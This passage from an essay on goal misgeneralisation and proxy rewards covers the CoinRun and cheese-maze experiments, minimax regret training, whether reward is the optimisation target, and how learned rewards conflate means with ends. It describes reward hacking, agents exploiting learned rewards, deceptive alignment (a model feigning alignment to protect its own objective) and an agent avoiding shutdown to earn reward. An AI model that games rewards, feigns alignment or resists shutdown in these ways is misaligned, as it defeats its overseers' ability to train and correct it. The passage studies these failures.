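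Probably very few adults would say it would. If so, surrogation seldom involves an identity belief that managers would accept on reflection. Unnsteinsson might reply that managers hold such a belief implicitly, and that it governs their choices when they are busy, though they would reject it if they thought about it. But attribute substitution explains the same choices without that belief, and it also explains why a manager would stop making them once she considers the harder question.

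## How training on a proxy leaves the goal undetermined

A company can tell its managers that a satisfaction score stands for happy customers, but a program trained by reinforcement learning usually gets only the score. If two aims would have earned the same rewards in every training case, the rewards do not favour either one. The program may then end up pursuing the wrong aim without having mistaken it for the right one.

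### Counting the cases that disagree

Suppose developers train tutoring programs on 100 topics, and the training could produce two kinds of planner. The learning tutor scores each lesson by its expected learning, and the marks tutor scores it by its expected marks. Teaching always adds 10 marks and 10 units of learning. On most topics the examiners set new questions every year, so teaching beats drilling on both measures. On the few topics with predictable questions, drilling adds its usual 14 marks and 2 units of learning. The learning tutor therefore teaches every topic, while the marks tutor drills only the predictable ones.

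| Predictable topics out of 100 | Marks per topic: learning tutor | Marks per topic: marks tutor | Learning per topic: learning tutor | Learning per topic: marks tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.08 | 10 | 9.84 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.4 | 10 | 9.2 |

When no topics are predictable, the tutors give identical lessons and earn identical rewards, however long training lasts. Two predictable topics are enough to make their losses differ, where loss is the shortfall from the best available reward. If the developers reward marks, the learning tutor falls short by 0.08 marks per topic, so training favours the marks tutor. If they could reward learning, the marks tutor would fall short by 0.16 units per topic, and training would favour the learning tutor. Adding cases where the proxy and the goal differ therefore helps only if the reward is correct in those cases.

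The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses separate names for the two problems. Goal misspecification occurs when people give a system an imperfect proxy for what they want, such as marks. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns the wrong general lesson from its training data, which can happen even if the reward is exactly right. In that case, the proxy is whatever the system has learned to pursue instead of the goal.

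*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training condition. The paper proves that if a training procedure may return any agent that is optimal in training, and the two objectives differ enough outside the training conditions, the procedure may return an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective there. The proof shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

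In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a program learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. It could learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. If her labels are always right in training, both policies are optimal, although they give different answers about code with a flaw too subtle for her to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if her training labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will predict what she would say. Training favours the marks tutor for the same reason when developers reward marks and some topics are predictable.

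### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

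Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, since the designers wanted the agent to collect coins and rewarded it only for that. But an agent that just ran to the right would have earned as much reward in every training level.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues needed more variation when they trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. They varied the size of the area in the top-right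 corner where the cheese could be, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until that area was quite large.

The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right, or it might have learned to head for the wall at the end. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Those moves were chosen by one part of the agent, the actor. Another part, the critic, estimated future reward and guided the actor's training, and it gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The same training had therefore produced two proxies in one agent, going right in the actor and reaching the wall in the critic.

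### What breaks the tie

Something other than the reward must explain why the agent learned to run right. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the goal. The proxy may depend on simpler features, or on features that the network's design helps it learn quickly. The proxy may also be denser, meaning that the system encounters it more often. For example, an agent that gets points only for opening chests, which happens rarely, has many more chances to pick up keys.

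It is hard to predict which features are easier to learn. In another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, but the effect also varied by feature, with crosses having the most influence and the colour black the least. Both groups trained image-processing networks with the same learning algorithm, so even similar systems don't all follow one ranking of simplicity.

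The order of training matters too. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents on one object and then on another. The agents often kept pursuing features of the first object that the second didn't have. If the objects shared a feature, the agents also came to value the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

A small model that Brown and Young fitted to the results shows how this can happen. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until they sum to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 8, all values start at zero, and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross 4 each. If the second stage rewards a black cross, cross already contributes 4, so training adds only 4 more, split evenly between cross and black, and cross ends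 at 6 and black at 2. Red stays at 4 because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

This imaginary agent would usually choose a red ring over a black one, even though its most recent training rewarded something black. The probability in the model is 1/(1 + e^−(4 − 2)), or about 88%. The model that Brown and Young fitted also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives they tried, but a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well. Order effects therefore exist but explain only a small part of the variation. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so some of the differences between agents may be due to chance.

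### Searching for disagreements

Two predictable topics in a hundred create a difference in loss, but training may not be precise enough to act on it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalised this point in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If at most a fraction ε of the training levels penalise the proxy, then some policy within that margin pursues the proxy in every level. For example, if coins are out of place in 2% of levels and training gets within 0.03 of the best average return, an agent that always ignores the coin can still fall within the margin.

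Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing what training aims at. A policy's regret on a level is the highest possible return there minus the policy's own return. An agent that always runs right has no regret on a level with the coin at the end, but a regret of 1 on a level where it runs past the coin. Minimax regret training uses an adversary to find the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and trains the agent on those. An agent that ignores the coin therefore sees more and more levels where ignoring it lowers its return. They prove that a policy within ε of the best by the minimax regret standard is also within ε of the best possible return after any change in how common the levels are.

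The guarantee assumes an ideal adversary, so the experimenters tested real methods in three simple games, varying the share of levels in which the proxy and the goal disagreed. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced agents that went for the corner instead of the cheese unless at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when the share was 1%. In a second maze, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, ordinary training succeeded once the share reached about 1%. The most flexible adversary performed well in all three games, at every share from one in 100,000 upwards, if the experimenters gave it the exact regret.

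Outside simple games, nobody knows the exact regret. When the same method estimated regret from the agent's best past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the third game, where the agent collects keys to open chests. High scores were rare on the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that training can include the levels where the proxy fails and that the reward is correct there. The second assumption is harder to meet. If the tutors' developers searched for high-regret topics while rewarding marks, the adversary would find the predictable topics, where the learning tutor earns 10 marks and could have earned 14. The search would then remove the learning tutor, which is the one the developers wanted.

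An agent may also learn from new levels without rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the coin after it continued to learn on levels with moved coins, where it received no reward information. From such levels, an agent can learn that the coin isn't always at the right-hand end, as it was in the original training, but not whether the reward was for reaching the coin or the end. A method like this therefore needs some other basis for preferring the coin.

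### Cheese in the middle of the network

An agent that runs past the coin may still represent it, and may do so separately from the end of the level rather than with a single state that covers both. Langosco and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. But the agent collected the coin slightly more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so something in the actor may still have responded to coins.

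Better evidence comes from a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5×5 area in the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separated. The mouse took the path to the cheese in about 71% of them, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was nearby. This effect depended partly on straight-line distance, even when there were walls in between.

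Mini and colleagues then examined the network about halfway through, where it has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high numbers appeared where the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

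Setting a single point in one channel to a high value, which changes one number out of 32,768, often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze, even though there was no cheese there. The edit didn't always work, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. But these channels meet all three conditions for a representation: they carry information about the cheese, the network uses that information, and the information can be wrong, as it was after the edit.

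Alex Turner, who worked on the same project, reports evidence that the mouse's tendency to go to the corner is at least partly separate from its tendency to go to the cheese. He and his colleagues computed a "cheese vector" from the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the same maze. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activity, the mouse ignored the cheese. Turner then found another vector that, when added, drew the mouse to the top-right corner in a range of mazes. Within limits, he could apply both vectors at once and change both behaviours. This independence would be hard to explain if a single state stood for both cheese and corner.

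But a later student project, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found that channels near the end of the network, where high activity seems to mean "go up" or "go right", reliably indicated the way to the cheese only in mazes like those in training. In other mazes, they often indicated the way to the corner. In 100 such mazes where the "go right" channel was very active, the mouse went right in 98, which led towards the cheese in only 33 and towards the corner in the other 65. With a similar "go up" channel switched off, the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner in 52% of mazes, up from 40%.

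These late channels are better candidates for a merged representation, since either the cheese or the corner can apparently activate them. But they may represent a direction, such as "up", rather than a destination. The simplest reading of all these results is that the network first represents the cheese separately and later combines several influences into a single choice of direction. Any network that chooses one direction must combine its influences somehow, and it can do so without treating the cheese and the corner as the same thing.

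These results may depend on where the cheese was placed during training. It could be anywhere in a 5×5 area, so a mouse that just went to the corner would often have missed it. Training therefore rewarded tracking the cheese over the last few squares. If the cheese had always been in exactly the same place, the network might never have developed channels that track it, just as the CoinRun critic seems not to have responded to the coin.

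### Features that a classifier has but doesn't use

An image classifier can similarly learn to rely on the background if most seabirds in its training photographs appear with water and most land birds with land. It may then mislabel a seabird in a forest. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained only the last layer of such classifiers, which turns the network's features into a label. They used a small set of images in which the background did not indicate the type of bird. This removed much of the fault, so the earlier layers must already have encoded a good deal about the birds themselves.

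Later in 2022, Izmailov and colleagues found in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that ordinary training often produces features about as good as those from methods designed to resist misleading backgrounds. Their quality depended heavily on the network's design and any earlier training, so the finding may not hold for all networks. The training sets also usually included a few birds on the wrong background, so training somewhat favoured learning what birds look like.

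If the classifier's last layer gave no weight to the bird, the classifier would carry information about the bird but not use it, so it would not represent the bird when choosing a label. In practice, such a classifier usually gives the bird some weight and the background too much. Its error is closer to relying on a bad indicator than to mistaking a forest for a bird.

The experiments are therefore evidence that not every failure of this kind comes from a merged representation. An agent that runs past a coin may have no representation of the coin, or it may have one that has too little influence on its actions. The agent behaves much the same either way, but the remedies differ. A developer can reweight an existing representation by retraining one layer on a small set of examples. If the representation doesn't exist, further training has to create it, and if a single representation stands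 for both the proxy and the goal, training has to split it.

### Building the objective in or pointing to it

So far the goal has been an object in a maze. More capable systems may also learn about their designers and their training, and a goal can enter a system by this second route. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between base objective and mesa-objective, call the first route internalisation and the second modelling.

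In internalisation, training adjusts the system's own objective until it matches the one that training rewards. A tutor that has internalised marks has a scoring rule that adds up marks. In modelling, the system learns about the training objective from its inputs, as it learns about anything else. A tutor might read the exam board's regulations and work out how exams are marked. This knowledge is part of its model of the world, and its scoring rule could then use this knowledge by giving a high score to whatever, according to that model, the developers reward.

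The difference would show if the exam board started giving marks for explanations. A tutor with the old marking scheme built into its scoring rule would need retraining, whereas a tutor that pointed to its model would only need to read the new regulations. Hubinger and colleagues expect modelling to become more likely when a system's inputs contain a lot of information about the training objective, because building the same information into the system's own objective would be redundant.

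Hubinger and colleagues also note that a system can model an objective without adopting it. A system could model exactly what its training rewards, have a different objective, and behave as training requires only so that training does not change that objective. They call this deceptive alignment. Such a system would represent both objectives accurately and distinguish between them.

Training can also leave undetermined what a scoring rule points to. Whenever marks and learning agree, "what the developers reward" and "what the developers want" pick out the same lessons, so training on those lessons can't determine which of the two the rule points to. Friedl and colleagues' program that predicts the engineer's verdict points to what the developers reward. A tutor could also point to what its developers want but falsely believe that they want marks. It could still represent marks and learning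 as different quantities and know that drilling produces more of one than the other.

### Does training make reward the target?

Reward itself is one of the many aims that can fit the training data equally well. Every coin the CoinRun agent collected brought it points, so "get points" fits its training as well as "get the coin" and "go right" do. People who describe reinforcement learning as training a system to maximise reward often assume that the system will pursue reward.

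Turner argued against this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). His argument starts from what reward does in common training methods. In one of the simplest, after action a in state s brings a reward R, the program's parameters θ change by

Δθ = ηR ∇log π(s, a),

where η is a small step size. The term ∇log π(s, a) is the direction of change that makes the action more probable, and R determines how far to go. Other things being equal, a drilling lesson that earns 14 marks therefore changes the program 1.4 times as much as a teaching lesson that earns 10. But R is part of the rule for changing the program and need not be part of the program. Turner concludes that reward reinforces whatever internal processes led to it, and that these processes could be about coins, drills or the right-hand side of the screen. A system might come to pursue reward too, but that would need its own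 explanation.

The CoinRun agent is a good example of what he describes. When the actor ran through the wall, it left the place the critic valued most, so the agent was not following even its own estimate of reward.

The most serious reply is that a system which understands its training and pursues reward for its own sake will do at least as well in training as one that pursues coins, other things being equal, and better whenever the reward is faulty. In an essay on how training could lead to an AI takeover, Ajeya Cotra (2022) argued that human feedback contains many such faults, so training would tend to favour systems that work out how to get the best ratings. The marks tutor's advantage of 0.08 in the table of 100 topics is an example of this effect.

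Turner's argument still has some force against this reply, because training can reinforce only what a system does. A tutor that never tries drilling will never earn the extra marks, so nothing will push it towards them. A policy that pursues reward as such also has to represent reward, which the CoinRun agent had little opportunity to learn to do. But both points become weaker as systems try more things and learn more about how people train them. Faulty rewards do seem to create pressure towards pursuing the reward, although Turner seems right that the update rule alone doesn't make this happen.

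Another reply concerns systems that never stop learning. A tutor that keeps learning must sometimes decide whether to try an unfamiliar lesson, weighing what it might find out against the marks it would give up. It probably couldn't make this trade-off well without estimating something like reward for both options. Many neuroscientists think that animals' brains represent the value of different options on a common scale for similar reasons. So reward, or an estimate of it, can be a success metric inside the system. But the system's actions need not aim at reward, just as a person who eats ice cream because she enjoys it need not be aiming at activity in her brain.

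Some planners predict reward explicitly and choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. Their designers made predicted reward the target, so Turner's point about the update rule doesn't apply to them, although such a planner may still have learned to predict the wrong thing.

### Did humans need a concept of genetic fitness?

Langosco and colleagues, like many others, compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but people generally care more about food and love than about maximising the number of their descendants. One explanation is that evolution couldn't have made humans pursue genetic fitness because our ancestors had no concept of it. If so, we can learn little from the comparison about systems that do have a concept of what their designers want.

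Part of this is clearly right. Nobody can choose between options by their expected genetic fitness without representing genetic fitness, just as the score-only tutor can't choose lessons for the sake of learning. The precise concept is also recent. Biologists generally credit the modern theory of inclusive fitness to W. D. Hamilton, who published it in 1964. It counts the effects of an individual's actions on relatives who share its genes.

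But biologists who understand Hamilton's theory don't usually start trying to maximise their fitness, so having the concept isn't enough. A defender could reply that the concept came too late. By the time a student learns about inclusive fitness, she already has strong desires for other things, and Brown and Young's agents show that early goals can persist through later training. Natural selection has also had only a few generations to favour people who care about the concept. This reply is plausible, but it changes the claim to one about timing, namely that a system needs the concept while its motives are still forming.

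Even that version has trouble with simpler concepts that our ancestors surely had, such as children, grandchildren and the size of a family. A strong desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have come much closer to genetic fitness than a taste for sweet food, without requiring any knowledge of genetics. Evolution did make most parents care about their children, but the lack of an exact concept can't explain why it didn't make the number of descendants the overriding aim of most people's lives.

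Two other explanations don't depend on missing concepts. In the conditions where people evolved, eating well, having sex and looking after children mostly went together with having descendants. Someone who pursued descendants directly would often have done the same things, so neither motive had much selective advantage over the other. Forecasting descendants is also difficult. A hungry person who had to estimate how each meal would affect how many great-grandchildren she had would probably eat worse than one who liked rich food. Langosco and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues (2010), who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward when they learn from a proxy reward than when they learn from the true one.

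The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim. Without the concept of genetic fitness, our ancestors could not have pursued it as such, but selection might have given them much the same motives even if they had understood it. Neither of the other two explanations requires anyone to have mistaken food or family for fitness.

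## Learned rewards that mix means with ends

When designers learn a program's reward from people's choices, the program can end up pursuing a means for its own sake, much as people enjoy food whether or not they want children. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumed she liked vegetables would keep cooking them, when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

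Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use this example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* to introduce an error they call conflation. The error is in the reward itself, whereas the agent that ran past the coin had been trained on a correct reward. They define conflation without referring to anyone's beliefs.

### The degree of conflation

The definition relates three functions that each give every state a number: the true reward r, which measures how good a state is in itself; the value function V\*; and the proxy reward r̂, which the agent is trained on.

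Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step over an unlimited time, so they don't discount later rewards. V\*(s) is the total reward that the best policy can expect from state s onwards, where each step counts only by how far its reward is above or below that policy's long-run average. The proxy conflates reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that for every state s

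c·r̂(s) + k = (1 − β)·r(s) + β·V\*(s).

The constants c and k appear because rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount to it everywhere, doesn't change which policies are best. β is the degree of conflation. If β is close to 0, the proxy is almost the true reward, and if β is 1, the proxy is the value function. Marklund and colleagues assume that r and V\* are not already equivalent up to scale and shift, which makes β unique.

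This definition describes a relation between functions, so a reward can conflate reward and value whatever the people involved think. For example, designers often add points for intermediate steps to speed up learning, and the resulting reward can meet the definition even though they know the steps are not what they want.

### Three states

Marklund and colleagues constructed a small example in which a few points for the means are disastrous, even though they guide the agent along the route that a person would take. The example has a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. The agent can move or stay. In the common state, moving takes it to the instrumental goal with probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always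 returns to the common state. Staying keeps it in the common state or at the instrumental goal.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent earns by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

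Now suppose that the proxy is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20, or 5 points, instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the instrumental goal and stay | −1 | 5 |

The proxy still gives 20 times as much for the terminal goal as for the instrumental goal. However, the agent can collect the 100 points only about once in 102 steps, but can collect the 5 points at every step. The policy that maximises the proxy is therefore the worst one under the true reward. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 at the instrumental goal would have the same effect.

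The result depends on how hard it is to leave the common state. If ε were 0.1, a full round would take 12 steps on average and earn 105 proxy points, or 8.75 per step. The agent would then earn more per step by moving on, and the faulty proxy would do no harm.

A small β is enough because the value function assigns a high value to the instrumental goal. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97 and the terminal goal about 99, because the 100 points are one certain step away from the instrumental goal. Mixing in even a little of this value greatly raises the instrumental goal's proxy reward. The proxy with 5 points has a β of about 0.06, and in this example any β above about 0.02 keeps the agent at the instrumental goal.

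Theorem 1 generalises this to any proxy that conflates reward and value to at least a fixed degree β\* > 0, whatever M and ε are. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward earns an average true reward of −1. The proof uses ε < β\*/3 and M > 9/β\*². These bounds are cautious, since at M = 100 they cover only β\* > 0.3.

### Where the error is costly

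Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in environments where the agent can't often visit some high-reward states, and can often visit some high-value states whose reward is well below average.

One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In one common treatment, a patient who feels compelled to wash her hands practises waiting before she washes, at first for perhaps a minute and then for longer. A reward learned from professional therapists' transcripts would probably give points for the short exercises. A cured patient leaves, so the AI therapist can earn the reward for a cure only once, but it can repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. In another case, the designers want an agent to shut down, and the learned reward gives points for steps towards shutting down. The agent could earn more by staying on and repeating those steps.

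Hand-written rewards have caused the same trouble. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a program learning to ride a bicycle got points for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination without arriving.

Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real cases, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V\*. The therapist and shutdown examples are therefore informal applications of the idea that the theorem doesn't cover.

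### How expectations enter a learned reward

A designer who writes a reward by hand can at least try to leave out the means. When a program learns the reward from people's choices, their expectations can enter it without anyone intending this. In the usual method, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied to video games and simulated robots, people watch two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and say which is better. A network assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. If these rewards add up to R₁ in the first clip and R₂ in the second, the predicted probability that a person chooses the first is

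1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices, and the agent then learns to maximise the network's output.

The formula assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example of why this is doubtful. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, but most people would probably prefer it. Knox and colleagues also collected people's choices between clips from a grid-based game. Regret, which measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best available ones, predicted these choices better than the sum of rewards in each clip.

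A regret model can also fail, because it assumes that the person knows which actions are best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure to its right. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left would reappear on the right, so she prefers a clip in which it goes left. A learner that has a correct model of the grid, and assumes that she has one too, would infer that she wants something on the left.

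They propose instead that people score a clip by its bootstrapped return, the sum of the rewards along the way plus the value the person attaches to the final state. This value reflects her beliefs about what will follow, which can be false. A person who cares only about winning at chess might prefer a clip that ends with her capturing the opponent's queen, because she expects the capture to lead to a win.

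### When the learned reward is the value function

Theorem 2 shows that if a person chooses by bootstrapped return and the learner uses the standard formula, the learned reward is the person's value function plus a constant. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of choices, each between two single steps from the same starting state. It also assumes that the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain of other states.

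Both clips start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels out. The person's choice therefore depends only on the difference in value between the two final states, V(s) − V(s′). The standard formula attributes the same choice to a difference in reward, r̂(s) − r̂(s′). To predict the person's choices correctly, the learner has to make these differences equal, and because the comparisons link all the states, r̂ and V can differ only by a constant. This holds even if V is incorrect. If V is V\*, the degree of conflation is 1.

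The three-state example meets these conditions. From the common state, a person can compare staying with reaching the instrumental goal, and from the instrumental goal she can compare staying with reaching the terminal goal. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, she would choose the terminal goal over staying at the instrumental goal about 88% of the time, and she would almost always choose the instrumental goal over staying in the common state. The learner would therefore give the instrumental goal a reward 97 points higher than the common state's, although its true reward is one point lower.

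If the person's values are V\* and the conditions of Theorem 2 hold, the policy that maximises the learned reward earns −1 in the three-state example (Theorem 3). This holds for every ε between 0 and 1 if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε is 0.01, M only has to be slightly above 1.01.

Theorem 2 covers an extreme case, in which every comparison is between single steps from the same state. The true reward then affects the choices only through the person's values, so a better formula alone could not recover it. Marklund and colleagues say that longer clips would produce a mixture of reward and value and that severe misalignment would still follow, but their theorems don't cover longer clips.

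Longer clips do make it possible to separate reward from value. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, a state in the middle of a clip contributes its reward to the score, while a state at the end contributes its value. A learner that fits one function for reward and another for value can therefore tell them apart by using clips in which the same state appears in different positions. They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5×5 grid. One of the two wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered their shared reward from either person's choices, although it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the values of the end states then cancelled out.

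A reward can also reflect expectations without trapping the agent. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Knox and others about rewards equal to the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. In the three-state example, such a reward would give 0 for moving and about −1.97 for each step spent at the instrumental goal, so the agent would move on. The value function traps the agent because it rewards being in a promising state, however long the agent stays there. But Knox and others found that agents did poorly in a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated the optimal advantage.

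### Evidence from Atari games

Besides their own example, Marklund and colleagues discuss one from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, completing the level ended the game, so the agent could earn the final reward only once, but it could return to the top of the ladder repeatedly. The learned reward gave points for being there, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

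This looks much like the three-state example, but the learned reward probably didn't come from people's expectations. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a program chose between clips by comparing their true game scores, with no expectations about what would happen afterwards. The agents that persistently exploited their rewards were trained on frozen copies of reward models from the best of several runs. The experiments with human annotators seem to have had only one run each, so those reward models probably learned from the program's choices.

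Ibarz and colleagues suggest another source of the error. Their reward models matched the game's reward less closely over short intervals than over long ones, and agents could exploit slightly mistimed rewards. A choice between two clips of 25 steps doesn't indicate which step earned the points, so the steps just before a success can get some of the credit. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggested that their method gives positive rewards to behaviour that typically comes before high reward. Marklund and colleagues cite this as evidence that people's choices depend on expected rewards, but Christiano and colleagues were explaining results from choices that a program had made. A learned reward can therefore mix means with ends even if the annotator judges each clip only by what happens in it.

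There is also some evidence that human annotators reward means as well as ends. Christiano and colleagues told their annotators to judge only what they saw in the clip, but in the racing game *Enduro* the annotators tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. This helped, and the agent did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's own score. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, the annotators of *Pong* and *Breakout* cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agents sometimes let the ball drop because they could then get an easy hit when play restarted. The *Breakout* annotators may just have been following instructions, since those Christiano and colleagues wrote for the game list hitting the ball as well as breaking the blocks.

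Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model. When annotators kept comparing new clips during training, they could rate a loop lower once the agent started to repeat it. This makes Theorem 3 somewhat less worrying, because the theorem assumes that a person always expects the best possible continuation. Someone who has watched an agent sit on a ladder for an hour would probably stop expecting it to fetch the key. But these were small networks playing simple games, and an annotator may not recognise a loop as easily in a long course of therapy.

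### Mill on money and virtue

People can also come to want a means as an end while understanding correctly what each is. In *Utilitarianism*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", since its worth lies in what it can buy. But people associate money with those things, and many come to want it for its own sake. Mill thought the same can happen with virtue, which people first want as a means to happiness and can come to love for itself, as a part of their happiness.

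A miser can explain the difference between coins and the dinners they could buy, and still prefer to keep the coins. Association has changed what he wants, and it could do this without changing any of his beliefs about money.

Mill's phrase "part of happiness" is harder to defend. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected that Mill could not admit that people desire money for itself while arguing that they desire only pleasure. Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and money is neither. Moore's objection is a serious problem for Mill's theory of what is good, but it doesn't cast doubt on Mill's observation about misers.

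Mill's miser has come to want money for itself, so an assistant that inferred this from his choices would be right. A woman saving for a house might make the same choices, and the assistant would be wrong to infer the same about her. Unlike the miser, the person in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example keeps the same ends, and only the learned reward treats the means as an end.

### What the person, the learner and the agent must represent

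The person who compares the clips can mislead the learner even if she knows exactly which states she wants for themselves and which she wants for what they lead to. Her choices only have to depend on what she expects to happen afterwards for them to mislead it in the way Theorem 2 describes. Bad timing can cause the error even if her choices don't depend on those expectations.

The reward learner can mix means with ends without believing that reward and value are the same. The standard method gives each state a single number, which has to account for every reason people have for preferring clips that contain that state. The learned reward is therefore much like the merged tutor's estimate, which served for both a pupil's marks and her learning. It contains no separate records of reward and value that a false belief could link, and separating them means adding a second function, as Marklund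 and Van Roy do. The developers who choose the standard formula needn't believe that value is reward either. They may know that the formula leaves out people's expectations and use it because it is simple.

The trained agent needs to represent the least, and in the three-state example a table with two entries is enough, one for moving in the common state and one for staying at the instrumental goal. A planner could reach the same policy by predicting the learned reward, as the score-only tutor predicts marks, without representing what the person wanted. A more capable agent might correctly represent that people want it to reach the terminal goal and still stay at the instrumental goal, unless its designers built it to treat the learned reward as uncertain evidence of what people want.

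## Planning with a proxy in place of the goal

Whether a planner can correct for a bad proxy depends on what it predicts and what it is unsure about. Three possible planners for the tutoring example all start by drilling, but only one of them can learn to stop.

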